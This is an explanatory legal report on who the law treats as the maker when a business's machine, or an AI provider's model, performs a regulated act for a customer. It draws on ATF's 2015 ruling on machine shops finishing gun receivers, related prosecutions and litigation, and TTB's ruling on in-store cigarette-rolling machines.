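# Who counts as the maker when a provider's tool performs a prohibited step for a user

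## Why it matters who counts as the maker

Many laws regulate an activity by placing duties on the person who carries it out. A business that manufactures firearms needs a licence, a company that exports certain computer chips needs a permit, and a producer of cigarettes owes tax on them. In this report, the maker is the person whom the law treats as having performed such an act, whether the act is manufacturing, exporting, copying a protected work or gaining access to a computer. The maker must fulfil the duties that come with the act and faces the penalties for neglecting them.

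The maker is usually easy to identify. A gunsmith who owns the lathe, chooses the design, cuts the metal and sells the result is the maker on any reading of the word. The answer is less clear when a business owns the machine, a customer asks for the product, and together they make something neither had permission to make. US authorities have met this problem with machine shops whose customers finish gun parts, tobacco shops that keep a cigarette-rolling machine, firms that order drugs, chemicals or chips from a contractor, and companies that rent out computing power. The same problem now arises with AI companies, because a customer can ask an AI model for a text, a program or, where the model controls machinery, a physical object, and the work happens on equipment that belongs to somebody else.

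### What depends on the word

Firearms law shows how much can depend on who counts as the maker. The U.S. Code's *Licensing* section forbids anyone to engage in the business of manufacturing firearms without first applying for and receiving a licence. The applicant must supply a photograph and fingerprints and pay a separate fee for each place of business. The federal firearms agency, ATF, requires a licence of companies as well as individuals. The licence lasts three years, according to *Qualifying to Do Business in NFA Firearms*, an ATF handbook chapter on weapons covered by the National Firearms Act. An unlicensed manufacturer breaks the law even if every weapon he makes is sound and every buyer is harmless.

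A licence brings other duties. NSSF's *Engaged in the Business* (2021), a factsheet from the firearms industry's trade association, describes what an ordinary gun owner would have to do if he needed one. He would have to keep federally mandated transaction records for life, open his premises, probably his own house, to a yearly ATF inspection, list opening hours for all seven days and comply with local zoning law. NSSF has an interest in making this look burdensome, but even allowing for that, the owner's conduct could be the same with or without these duties, and whether he had them would depend on how broadly a phrase applied.

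Export control has a second such term, "exporter", whose meaning is less obvious. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the main export licensing system, defines an exporter in its *Definitions of Terms* as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The airline that flies the cargo abroad is an "exporting carrier", and the firm that arranges the shipment is a "forwarding agent". Either may do more of the physical work than the exporter. So the maker need not be the person whose hands or equipment perform the act.

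An exporter has to check where its goods are going, and failing to check can be expensive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*, a trade law firm's report, describes a company whose goods went to a firm on a restricted list. The exporter's customer had designated that firm to assemble and test the goods, and the exporter's screening system missed it because of a data-entry error. BIS still imposed a penalty but reduced it because the company had reported itself. The maximum at that time was $364,992 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The law firm's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* describes another case, in which BIS alleged that a company had sold goods through distributors to restricted parties in China over three years. The company knew where the goods were going but did not know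 that it needed a licence, which BIS attributed to its lack of any formal compliance policy.

### Doing the act and helping with it

A person is directly liable when he does the prohibited act himself, as a robber does when he empties the till. A person is secondarily liable when he helps or causes someone else to do the prohibited act, as a friend does when he drives the robber to the shop, knowing the plan and wanting it to work. A taxi driver who takes the robber there without knowing the plan is not liable.

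Under US federal law, virtually every crime carries the same punishment for an accomplice as for the person who commits it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020). But the prosecutor must prove different things to convict an accomplice. The accomplice must have associated himself with the venture, taken part in it as something he wished to bring about, and tried to make it succeed. The prosecutor must also show that someone completed the offence, and that the accomplice knew of it beforehand, early enough to walk away.

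Two rules of accomplice law bear on machines and their customers. Someone who causes an offence through an unknowing intermediary can be punished as though he had committed it himself, and the intermediary is not liable. Customers also sometimes escape liability. In *United States v. Farrar*, the Supreme Court held that drinkers at a speakeasy could not be prosecuted for aiding its unlawful sale of liquor, and it reached a similar result for the patrons of a gambling den. So when a statute forbids selling or making a thing but doesn't mention ordering it, the person who ordered it may be neither maker nor accomplice.

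Suppliers of general goods and services are hard to hold liable as helpers, and the Supreme Court recently made it harder. Mexico sued American gun manufacturers for aiding the unlawful sales that arm its drug cartels, and the Court unanimously dismissed the case. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reproduces the opinion at length. The justices reasoned that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for customers' crimes merely because he knows that some of them will misuse his goods. To be liable, a supplier has to go roughly as far as Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the justices contrasted with the ordinary merchant and whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. A typical doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain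 tablets a month, at least three hundred times as much morphine. It also gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

In March 2026 the Court took the same approach to copyright. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Court found the evidence insufficient. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A separate doctrine, vicarious liability, doesn't require knowledge of the specific infringement, but the defendant must profit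 directly from it and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The appeals court had held that Cox did not profit directly, because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online. Two justices agreed with the result but objected that the majority had narrowed secondary liability without good reason. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to also make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringements.

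If the law can seldom hold a supplier liable for helping a user, then the supplier's liability depends largely on whether it counts as the maker, the one who did the prohibited act.

### What a maker must know

A knowledge standard sets how much a party must know to be responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) explains the usual levels with the example of a glass at a rooftop bar. A patron acts knowingly if he drops the glass into a crowd, practically certain that it will hit someone but not aiming to hurt anyone. He acts recklessly if he leaves it on the ledge, aware that it may well fall on somebody. He is negligent if the danger never occurs to him but would have occurred to a reasonable person.

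The US export rules set a standard for knowledge somewhat lower than practical certainty. It includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer that awareness when a person wilfully avoids the facts. Under such a standard, ignorance would be little help to someone who buys a nearly new bicycle from a stranger for a tenth of its price and deliberately doesn't ask where it came from.

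Strict liability does not depend on fault. Speeding is the standard example, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *An experiment in the law as algorithm* uses it. The prosecution has to show that the driver voluntarily did the act, but not that he meant to speed or knew that he was speeding. In civil law, where liability depends on fault, the victim bears the loss if the defendant took due care. Under strict liability, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Strict Liability*, the person responsible for the danger pays regardless.

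The classic American case is *United States v. Balint* (1922), in which the defendants had sold derivatives of opium and coca without the tax form that federal law required. They argued that the government had to prove they knew what the drugs were. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that Congress meant every dealer "to ascertain at his peril" whether the statute covered his goods. The Court thought it relevant that a seller can find out what he is selling, while a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he knew.

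Makers are not always strictly liable. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a survey of the mental element in federal crimes, shows that courts normally presume Congress wanted proof of a guilty mind, and that the Supreme Court has since confined *Balint* to limited circumstances. Those circumstances mostly involve rules about dangerous things, with fairly small penalties, where the defendant at least knows he is handling something dangerous. Courts also weigh, among other factors, how easily the defendant could have discovered the facts. In a prosecution over an unregistered firearm, for instance, the Court required proof that the owner knew of the features that brought his gun within the statute.

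Even with that caution, the law burdens a maker more than a helper. The government may be able to penalise a maker without proving what he knew, which it can almost never do to a helper. In the Mexican case, the Court observed that failing to act rarely amounts to aiding a crime unless there is an independent duty to act. A licensing law creates such duties in advance for the people it covers. A supplier who falls within the law's definition therefore breaks the law by leaving customers unchecked, which other suppliers can usually do legally.

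### Providers, deployers and users

An AI service tends to involve at least three parties. The provider develops a model and offers it to others. The deployer is a business that uses the model in its own product or work. The user asks for the result, either through the deployer or directly from the provider. The European Union's AI Act has its own definitions of provider and deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain that can be longer, with further operators adding their own processing before the system reaches the user.

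Firms in such a chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, and some risks appear only when one firm's technology is combined with another's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a business building on someone else's model depends on the developer's assurances about how the model behaves. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can see little because it deals only with its own contractual partners. This weakens the reasoning of *Balint*. It is fair to make a druggist find out what is in a bottle he holds, but it is less clear what a company should have to find out about its customers' customers.

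Several writers conclude that responsibility should be divided. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would allocate it by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a deployed system as layers held by different parties, and argues that recording a downstream business as the owner does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, proposes settling the allocation before deployment in a table that names who is responsible for tasks such as model design, approval, operation and incident response. These schemes suit compensation, because a court can split damages in proportions. They suit licensing less well, because a licence cannot be split that way and someone must hold a whole one when the work is done.

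How much a provider can see and stop depends on how it distributes its model. A hosted model runs on computers the provider controls, so the provider can inspect requests, refuse them and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numerical values set in training, and run the model themselves. The provider can't shut down those copies. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds the same problem with an open-source AI agent, a program that acts on its own to complete a task. The project has no central kill switch, so formal responsibility for it doesn't bring the power to stop it. The provider of an open-weight model looks something like the seller of a milling machine. A hosted provider looks more like a shop that keeps the machine and runs it on request, though how far that likeness goes is open to argument.

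### A part, a mill and three parties

Suppose provider P hosts a general-purpose AI model, and deployer D runs an online machining service in which the model works as an agent and operates D's mill. Customer C uploads a scan of an unfinished metal part, posts the part to D's workshop, and asks for an item that only a licensed maker may produce. The model plans the cuts and sends the commands, the mill cuts the metal, and D posts the finished item back, perhaps without anyone at D having read the order. None of the three has a licence, although someone needed one before the cutting began.

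D owns the mill, C owns the part, and P owns the computers that issued the commands. Who started the machine is harder to settle. C's order started the job, D had configured its service to accept orders without further approval, and P's model sent the signal that turned the spindle. C specified the product by naming the item it wanted. The model chose the tools and the depth and sequence of the cuts, which C could not have done and may not have understood.

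D earns money from the job and P from the use of its model, and how each charges could matter, as Cox's flat fee did. But C may have gained the most, by obtaining an item that it could not lawfully have made for sale itself. C also knows what the part is for. D has the part on its premises and could look at it. P can read whatever passes through its model, but it deals with D and may not know that C exists.

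The parties may also differ in whether they know the rule. C may know it and have chosen an automated service for that reason, or may never have heard of it. D works in the trade and could be expected to know it. P's model quite possibly learned the text of the statute in training and could recite it. Whether that counts as knowledge by P, the company, is a question that did not arise with the druggist in 1922.

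Small changes to the facts change the parties' roles. If C lied about the part to get the order past D's checks, D begins to look like an innocent intermediary. If P had released its model's weights and D ran the model on a computer beside the mill, P would not see or start the job and might earn nothing from it, though D and C would act exactly as before.

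## Gun parts finished on a machine shop's equipment

The automated workshop in that example has a close human precedent. In the early 2010s, some American machine shops let customers finish a gun part on the shop's own computer-controlled mill. The shopkeeper set up the job, the customer pressed the start button, and the shopkeeper claimed that the customer had made the gun. In January 2015, ATF published a ruling explaining why it considered the shop the maker.

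### The part that counts as a gun

The shops relied on a gap in the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Act requires a licence for anyone who manufactures guns as a business, but not for a private person who makes a gun for his own use. His gun also needs no serial number as long as he doesn't sell it or pass it on.

The Act also treats one component as a gun by itself. An earlier statute had covered "any part or parts" of a firearm. Congress decided that controlling every small part was impractical and in 1968 chose the "frame or receiver" instead, according to ATF's *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms*, a presentation for the gun trade. The receiver is the housing that holds the working parts together. It can't fire a shot, but its manufacturer must stamp it with a serial number, and a licensed dealer must run a background check on whoever buys it. These duties don't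 apply to barrels, stocks or triggers.

Suppliers sell "blanks", also known as 80% receivers, which have the general shape of a receiver but need more machining before they can hold a trigger and hammer. For years ATF did not class a typical blank as a firearm, so anybody could buy one without a background check. A buyer who finished the blank at home had a gun that nobody could trace, and he had broken no federal law if he was allowed to own guns. He needed machinery and some skill to finish it, and a shop with a good mill could supply both.

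### The position before 2015

The Act defines a manufacturer as someone in the business of manufacturing firearms "for purposes of sale or distribution". To be in that business, a person must do the work as a regular trade, mainly for livelihood and profit "through the sale or distribution of the firearms manufactured". A gunsmith who repairs guns or fits special barrels needs only a dealer's licence, which does not require him to mark the guns he works on.

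For decades ATF distinguished gunsmiths from manufacturers by whether the gun was intended for sale. *Manufacturing NFA Firearms*, a chapter of ATF's handbook, acknowledges that the two do the same physical work on a firearm and that only the purpose differs. A gunsmith who works on a customer's own gun for that customer's use is gunsmithing, but he is manufacturing if he does identical work on guns that somebody will later sell.

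Ficaretta and Reeves, in *ATF Publishes Ruling 2015-1 with New Rules*, trace this position to a 1955 tax ruling. Under that ruling, a gunsmith could assemble a whole firearm from materials a customer supplied, and charge for labour and parts, without becoming a manufacturer. Ficaretta was a lawyer at ATF for 26 years, so her account of its practice deserves some weight, although by 2015 she was advising the industry.

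In December 2010 ATF relaxed the rules further with Ruling 2010-10, which let gunsmiths do contract work for licensed manufacturers on a dealer's licence if they did not own the guns, received them already marked, and returned them to the manufacturer afterwards. Ficaretta and Reeves report that many in the trade read this as covering every manufacturing process, including machining blanks. That was a generous reading of a ruling about guns that already had serial numbers, but the older practice gave it some support.

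### How ATF reached its answer

ATF (2015) set out its new position in Ruling 2015-1. Because the Act does not define "manufacturing", ATF turned to *Broughman v. Carver*, a 2010 decision in which a federal appeals court had relied on a dictionary. The court held that to manufacture is to make something into a product suitable for use, and that a gunsmith who assembled guns from component parts was therefore a manufacturer.

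The Act also defines both the complete weapon and the receiver as firearms, and the court in *Broughman* had held that someone who makes either is a manufacturer. ATF concluded that a business can manufacture a firearm at two stages, first by turning a blank into a receiver, and then by machining an existing receiver so that it will work in a weapon. A shop can therefore still be a manufacturer even if the part was already a receiver when it arrived.

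So far the reasoning is easy to accept, since a tailor who sews a suit from a customer's cloth has made the suit. But a manufacturer under the Act must also sell or distribute what he makes, and few people would say the tailor distributes the suit when the customer picks it up. ATF needed a reason to treat the machine shop differently from the tailor, and it also had to explain why an ordinary gunsmith, who returns guns to their owners every day, would not become a distributor too.

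It answered that a repaired gun goes back as the same gun, whereas machining creates a different one. The customer brings in a blank, or a receiver that cannot yet work, and leaves with a new firearm under the Act, which the shop "distributes" by handing it to him. By the same logic, it doesn't matter that he owned the metal throughout. Returns to a licensed manufacturer remain exempt because the Act already gives licensees special privileges when they deal with each other, such as sending guns across state lines without a background check.

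Ficaretta and Reeves object that neither the Act nor its regulations define "distribution" and that ATF supplied its own definition. That definition does seem to be the weakest part of ATF's reasoning. The requirement that the shop be "engaged in the business" also depends on it, because a machining fee is profit "through" distribution only if returning the part is distribution.

ATF then considered shops whose customers work the machines themselves, under instruction and usually for a fee. It held that a business may not avoid the licence requirement by letting people use equipment "under its dominion and control" where the business controls access to the equipment and its use. The rule covers temporary stalls at gun shows as well as permanent workshops. The shops had said they were helping customers make guns, but ATF said that such a business is itself manufacturing, even though unlicensed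 individuals "may have assisted" it.

This is the control-of-equipment test, under which the maker is whoever controls access to the machine and its use. Federal tobacco regulators had already applied nearly the same test to cigarette-rolling machines in shops. ATF's wording is narrower than a general definition of a maker. It describes what a business "may not avoid", and it applies to businesses that have the machine, decide who may use it and hand over the result. It does not cover a neighbour who lends his drill press for an evening, because he controls the press but is not in business.

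ATF gave little argument for basing its test on who controls the equipment rather than on what the customer does. The justification has to come from an earlier passage in the ruling, on tracing. ATF reasoned there that if a gunsmith could machine blanks for unlicensed customers without a manufacturer's licence, he would escape the duty to mark his guns precisely because his customers were unlicensed. People could buy an unregulated casting, pay someone else to do the substantial machining, and assemble a weapon with no marks and no production record. ATF thought this an "absurd result" under a statute meant to help police trace guns used in crime.

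Ficaretta and Reeves reply that the supposedly absurd result had been happening since before 1968 without government intervention. Another difficulty is that a gun finished at home on the owner's equipment is just as hard to trace, and Congress allows it, so tracing alone can't explain why the shop needs a licence and the hobbyist does not. The better explanation combines tracing with the fact that the shop is a business. It produces guns for many strangers, it can engrave a number and keep a ledger at modest cost, and inspectors know where to find it.

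On this reasoning, the machining service in the earlier example, D, is the maker of the finished part because D decides who may use its mill and distributes the part by mailing it back to C. It would not matter that C placed the order or that P's model chose the cuts. P's position is less certain, because P's software directs the tool but D decides whether that software may run the mill at all. ATF did not consider a machine that one business owns and another business's program operates. It also limited the ruling to the Gun Control Act and declined to interpret the National Firearms Act, the separate statute that covers machine guns and silencers.

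### Two shops and a start button

Federal prosecutors charged two California shop owners over this kind of work in 2014, before the ruling. Neither case ended with a decision on whether pressing the button made the customer the maker.

Daniel Crowninshield, known on gun forums as "Dr-Death", ran a metal shop in North Sacramento called C&G Tool and advertised on at least one forum. In April 2016 he pleaded guilty to unlawfully manufacturing and dealing in firearms and to possessing an unregistered machine gun (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Sacramento Man Pleads Guilty to Manufacturing Guns, Dealing in Firearms*, 2016). He admitted running an unlicensed manufacturing business and making receivers on computer-controlled machines, without background checks or paperwork. In February 2017 a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison (Watkin, *Dr. Death Sentenced to Prison for Selling 3D Printed Gun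 Parts*, 2017).

Crowninshield's guilty plea settled what he admitted but produced no ruling on the argument he might have made at trial. His lawyer had earlier told the Associated Press (2016) that he helped customers make their own parts and did not believe he was doing anything illegal. He also had reasons to plead guilty that had nothing to do with the button. Weingarten, in *Prohibited Possessor Plea Bargain in 80% Receiver/Machine Shop Case*, points out that Crowninshield's domestic violence convictions barred him from having guns, and that the indictment listed six counts with a combined maximum of 55 years.

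Accounts of what Crowninshield's customers did are hard to reconcile. Boing Boing's *Unmarked assault rifle sales land CNC-mill gunsmith in prison* (2017) quotes the Justice Department's version, in which a skilled machinist milled the blank and had the customer press a button or put his hands on the machinery as a "pretext" for the customer to claim authorship. Weingarten quotes forum users who gave a different account. One said he had watched half a dozen customers, and that each positioned and clamped the part himself while Crowninshield took care not to touch anything. Another had the story from someone he knew.

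An undercover agent's visit, described in an affidavit that Weingarten also reproduces, falls somewhere between the two. The agent paid $920 for three blanks and the machine work on them. Crowninshield placed the first blank in a jig, a holder that keeps the part in position, then guided the agent through loading the mill, closing the door and pressing the button. The agent did some of the drilling afterwards, with help. The agent had told Crowninshield that he had never done this before.

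If the government's "pretext" account is right, the case is simple, because the machinist did the work and the customer's gesture was a sham. The control-of-equipment test applies if the forum users are right and the customers really operated the mill. Jill Snyder, the ATF special agent in charge, described the shop that way in the U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement of the plea, saying Crowninshield had let people he knew nothing about make guns illegally on his equipment, for profit.

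Weingarten, who is sympathetic to such shops, concluded from the case that a shop should not sell the blanks itself and should be able to document that its owner never touched them, perhaps by having customers wear red gloves and filming their hands. Following this advice might have helped rebut the charge of pretext, but it would be useless under Ruling 2015-1, because the shop still owns the mill and decides who uses it.

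Joseph Roh's prosecution came closer to testing the question. CNN's *He sold illegal AR-15s* reports that Roh, who ran a warehouse south of Los Angeles, wrote to ATF in 2013 to ask whether the "build parties" he had been holding were legal. At these parties, he explained, the customer put the part into the machine and pushed the start button. ATF answered that he would need a manufacturer's licence if the parties produced anything it classed as a firearm. The agency had therefore told at least one shop something like Ruling 2015-1 more than a year before publishing it, which weakens the complaint that the ruling came without warning.

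Roh carried on, and ATF sent him a cease-and-desist letter on December 23. He then started a "gun club" with a $25 membership, reasoning that he was no longer serving the general public. In January 2014 two undercover agents visited the warehouse. One of them paid the $25 and agreed to buy two rifles at $1,000 each. Roh invited him to press the green button on the mill and told him, "That basically means that you did it — believe it or not." Roh's staff oversaw the machining, and Roh added the remaining parts. Records that agents seized a month later listed 19 convicted felons, six domestic abusers and one person barred on mental health grounds among his customers.

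Few facts were in dispute at the four-day trial, and the main question was what counts as a receiver. The regulation then in force described a part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. An AR-15 divides these between an upper and a lower half, and ATF had long treated the lower half alone as the receiver. In April 2019 Judge James Selna issued a tentative order rejecting that classification because, he found, no reasonable person would think the regulation covered the lower half. Roh had therefore not broken the law by manufacturing receivers, but the judge found him guilty of selling completed firearms without a licence.

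Prosecutors feared that a final order would undo the regulation of AR-15s across the country, CNN's sources said, so they made a deal. Roh would plead guilty to the remaining charge, and if he stayed out of trouble for a year, he could withdraw the plea and they would dismiss the case. The order never became final. The finding about sales suggests that Selna thought the customers had bought rifles from Roh rather than made their own, but it doesn't decide whether pressing the button made a customer the maker. Roh supplied the parts, assembled the guns and charged for each one, and a court could convict him of dealing on those facts without deciding who had run the mill.

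### Selling the machine

The outcome changes if the business sells the mill. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, sells a desktop machine called the Ghost Gunner that can finish a blank at home. The buyer may use the same kind of blank as Roh's customers and start the machine in much the same way, but the seller no longer controls access to it. The seller never handles the finished receiver, so it cannot return or distribute it. On ATF's reasoning, the buyer is the maker. He needs no licence if he makes the gun for himself.

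There is a practical reason to treat Roh, but not the seller of a mill, as the manufacturer. Roh saw each customer and each part, so he could have checked the customers, marked the parts and kept records. The seller of a mill sees the buyer once and can't know what he will cut with it or who else will use it. If the seller counted as the manufacturer, it would have to engrave guns it will never see. Some people will still think the distinction arbitrary, because the seller may have done as much as Roh, or more, to put an unmarked gun in a stranger's hands.

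Lawmakers who want to reach such sellers have therefore regulated the tool directly. California restricts the sale of milling machines whose sole or primary function is to make firearms. San Diego County, together with the gun control group Giffords Law Center, sued Defense Distributed and related companies under the state's laws over the Ghost Gunner and a second machine, the Coast Runner. *Court Blocks Texas Ghost Gun Manufacturer From Selling in California* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that in March 2025 a state court granted a preliminary injunction barring sales of the two machines while the case continues. A seller breaks a law like California's by selling the machine, so nobody has to decide who made any particular gun.

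The companies argued that the Second Amendment protects them. In a tentative ruling quoted by Courthouse News, Judge Loren Freestone replied that there had been "no freewheeling historical right to manufacture one's own firearms". Legislators have wide room to restrict the machines if he is right. Otherwise, the ban on selling them is vulnerable, and a rule that closes machine shops to people who can't afford a mill may be too.

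Legislators have since turned to 3D printers. Proposals in New York, Washington state and California in early 2026 would require printers to detect designs for gun parts and block their printing. The printer company would not become the maker of a user's gun, but it would have to build in a block that works after the sale, when the company can no longer refuse jobs itself.

In 2022, ATF, the federal firearms regulator, issued a rule that defines a receiver to include an unfinished one that a buyer can readily complete. Officials deciding whether a buyer can do so may consider the jigs, templates, tools and instructions that the seller provides with it. In ATF's presentation, a blank sold with a compatible jig is a receiver, but an AR-15 blank sold with no such aids and without the critical interior work is not. The same blank can therefore be a firearm or not depending on the aids sold with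 it. A company that sells one that counts as a firearm needs a licence, no matter who makes the final cut.

The rule also stated expressly that the lower half of an AR-15 is its receiver, which fixed the defect that had undone the case against Roh. Under the rule, a private person may still make a gun for personal use without marking it, but a licensed business that takes such a gun into its inventory must put a serial number on it within seven days.

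The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025 by seven votes to two. The justices considered whether ATF had exceeded its authority under the Act, but not whether the rule was constitutional (Reuters, 2026). In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas whose earlier decision against the rule the Supreme Court had overturned, held that the rule was unconstitutionally vague. He also held that it violated the Second Amendment, because it restricts access to the components people need to make their own guns. He thought that self-manufacture had been "common and indeed foundational" in early America, nearly the opposite of what Judge Freestone had found.

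O'Connor's order protects Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, for some of the company's products. The rule remains in force for everyone else, according to Josh C in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. A machine shop could try to extend O'Connor's reasoning by arguing that if a right to make guns includes a right to buy unfinished parts, it also includes a right to use somebody else's mill. The shop would still have to explain why a licence requirement, which Congress has long imposed on gun businesses, infringes its customers' right.

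### Objections to the 2015 ruling

Gun groups immediately complained that ATF had broadened a word that Congress left undefined. NRA-ILA (2015), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, warned that the costs could force some gunsmiths to stop doing work they already did. A shop that became a manufacturer had to mark and record each gun and run background checks. It also had to register under the State Department's arms rules, which cost at least $2,250 a year, according to Ficaretta and Reeves. NRA-ILA added that if the customer lived in another state, his finished part would have to go through a licensed dealer in that state.

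Ficaretta and Reeves were more troubled by the procedure. They thought ATF had reversed more than fifty years of practice without inviting the public comment that a regulation would have required. ATF said it had only "clarified" Ruling 2010-10, but ATF's *Rulings* defines that word as applying to language that has caused confusion, not to a change of position. ATF has a fair case on the 2010 ruling, because that ruling concerned guns that a licensed manufacturer had already marked. Its case is much weaker on the older practice, which let a gunsmith build a gun from a customer's own materials.

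The procedure matters more now than it did in 2015. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Judges have also been willing to reject ATF's interpretations. In June 2026 a federal judge in Texas vacated a 2024 rule on who is "engaged in the business" of dealing in guns, the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026) reported.

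The end of deference may weaken Ruling 2015-1 less than it seems to. Courts never gave informal rulings the full deference they gave to regulations. ATF also won *VanDerStok* after the Court had given up deference, which shows that it can win on the statute's words alone. ATF would have a good chance of persuading a court that a shop that mills a blank is manufacturing. It would have a harder time with "distribution", because the ordinary meaning supports its position less and a judge might reasonably hesitate to convict someone on a definition the agency wrote.

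The licensing requirement comes from the Act, so it would remain even if a court rejected Ruling 2015-1. ATF made this point about the rule on dealers in *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, and it applies here. Prosecutors charged Crowninshield and Roh before the ruling existed.

In his post *May a machine shop allow customers to use their machinery*, the lawyer John Pierce describes an enthusiast who owned a machine shop and wanted to invite fellow shooters to finish their own blanks there. The owner would show them how each machine worked, and they would do the cutting. Pierce told him, with regret, that the event would violate the ruling.

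That may be too cautious for a single free afternoon. The Act requires a regular trade carried on mainly for livelihood and profit, and an agency ruling can't remove that condition. But ATF expressly included associations and societies, and it mentioned benefits other than fees, so a lawyer could hardly promise the client that he was safe. Roh sold a $25 club membership on the spot to an agent who had come to buy a rifle, which shows why ATF would resist a general exception for clubs. The strict approach burdens groups that really are teaching a craft, whose members would be breaking no law if each owned a mill.

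Ruling 2015-1 still appears to be in force. ATF's *Firearms Rulings* page, last updated in August 2025, lists it, as does the agency's *Rules and Regulations Library*. The presentation on the 2022 rule describes the ruling as "clarified", and the rule's definition of a gunsmith supports it, since that definition covers services on "existing firearms" and excludes people who manufacture receivers by completing them. In May 2026 ATF was still reviewing the 2022 rule under an executive order on gun rights and had proposed no changes to it. O'Connor's decision concerned the sale of parts and did not change the legal position of machine shops.

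## Cigarettes rolled on a shop's machine

More than four years before ATF ruled on gun parts, another federal agency had to decide who makes a product when a customer operates a shop's machine. Tobacco shops and some convenience stores had installed cigarette-rolling machines about the size of a cash dispenser. A customer paid for 200 cigarettes, the number in a carton, and the shop gave him loose tobacco and empty filtered paper tubes. He fed both into the machine, followed the prompts on its touchscreen, and left about eight minutes later with his cigarettes in a plastic bag.

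The shops said that they sold materials and access to a machine, and that the customer made the cigarettes. If they were right, nobody owed cigarette tax. The *Internal Revenue Code* requires the manufacturer to pay the tax on tobacco products, but its definition of a manufacturer excludes a person who produces them "solely for the person's own personal consumption or use". A smoker can therefore roll cigarettes for himself at home without a permit, much as a hobbyist can make himself a gun.

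### What the tax was worth

The federal tax on a carton of 200 cigarettes was $10.066, and shops were charging between $16.02 and $25.50 a carton, so the tax would have been between 39% and 63% of the price. At the cheapest shop, it would have left $5.95 to cover the tobacco, the tubes, the machine and the staff. One producer of the machines advertised a profit based on making 50 cartons in a ten-hour day, and the tax on that output comes to about $503.

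The loose tobacco had usually been taxed already, at $24.78 a pound for roll-your-own tobacco or $2.83 for pipe tobacco, rates the U.S. Code still sets. A carton takes about eight ounces, so the tax on its tobacco was $12.39 at the first rate and $1.42 at the second. Factory cigarettes were taxed at about $10.07 a carton, so a shop using roll-your-own tobacco was worse off than a factory. The business made sense mainly with pipe tobacco, which saved the shop about $8.65 a carton.

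Congress had widened the gap in 2009, when it raised tobacco taxes to pay for children's health insurance but raised the rate on pipe tobacco by less. Mailhot (2012) quotes Senator Baucus complaining that companies were relabelling roll-your-own tobacco as pipe tobacco, and that even gas stations had bought rolling machines to take advantage of the lower rate.

### Why the shop was the manufacturer

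The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), which collects these taxes for the Treasury, responded in September 2010 with Ruling 2010-4. TTB and ATF were one agency until Congress split them, which may help explain why their arguments are so alike.

TTB's ruling *Cigarette-making Machines in Retail Establishments* (2010) treats forming tobacco into a roll and wrapping it as manufacturing a cigarette. In these shops the machine did both, so TTB concluded that the machine, not the customer, made the cigarettes. A machine can't hold a permit or pay tax, so TTB looked for the person with ultimate control over it. That was the retailer, who decided who could use the machine and when. It made no difference whether an employee or a customer loaded the tobacco. The exemption for personal use did not cover the retailer, because he wasn't going to smoke the cigarettes.

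TTB also looked at the transaction as a whole. The customer paid the price of a carton and received 200 cigarettes indistinguishable from factory-made ones. TTB gave more weight to the substance of the business than to its form, which it believed the shops had arranged so that smokers could buy cigarettes without the proper tax.

The argument about control is better than the argument about substance. Saying that the customer bought finished cigarettes assumes that the shops sold cigarettes, which they denied. TTB added that it had long required permits from people who hand-roll cigars for customers in shops, but that precedent helps little because a cigar roller plainly does the work himself.

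The evidence of control was stronger. One lease that TTB reviewed required the shop to charge a set price per carton, produce a minimum number of cigarettes each month and provide a full-time employee to help customers. A customer who uses such a machine for eight minutes doesn't control much. But the same lease gave the machine's owner considerable control over the shop, and TTB did not count the owner as a manufacturer. TTB evidently meant control over each use of the machine on the premises, not control over the terms of the business.

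### Beer brewed on the premises

A lawyer for the machine companies, writing in Smokeshop's *In-Store RYO Production* (2011), argued that shops with rolling machines were indistinguishable from "brew-on-premises" shops, where customers make beer for their own households on the shop's equipment. TTB, which also taxes beer, allows customers to do this without paying tax. The exemption for home-made beer is worded much like the one for tobacco.

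According to TTB's *Beer FAQs*, a brewing shop may supply the space, equipment, ingredients and advice, and may clean the tanks and control the temperature. Its staff may not add sugar, filter the beer or help bottle it, and a shop that breaks these rules may legally become a brewery. The shop controls the equipment in either case, so for beer TTB identifies the maker by who does the work. A tobacco shop whose staff did not operate the machine could have passed that test.

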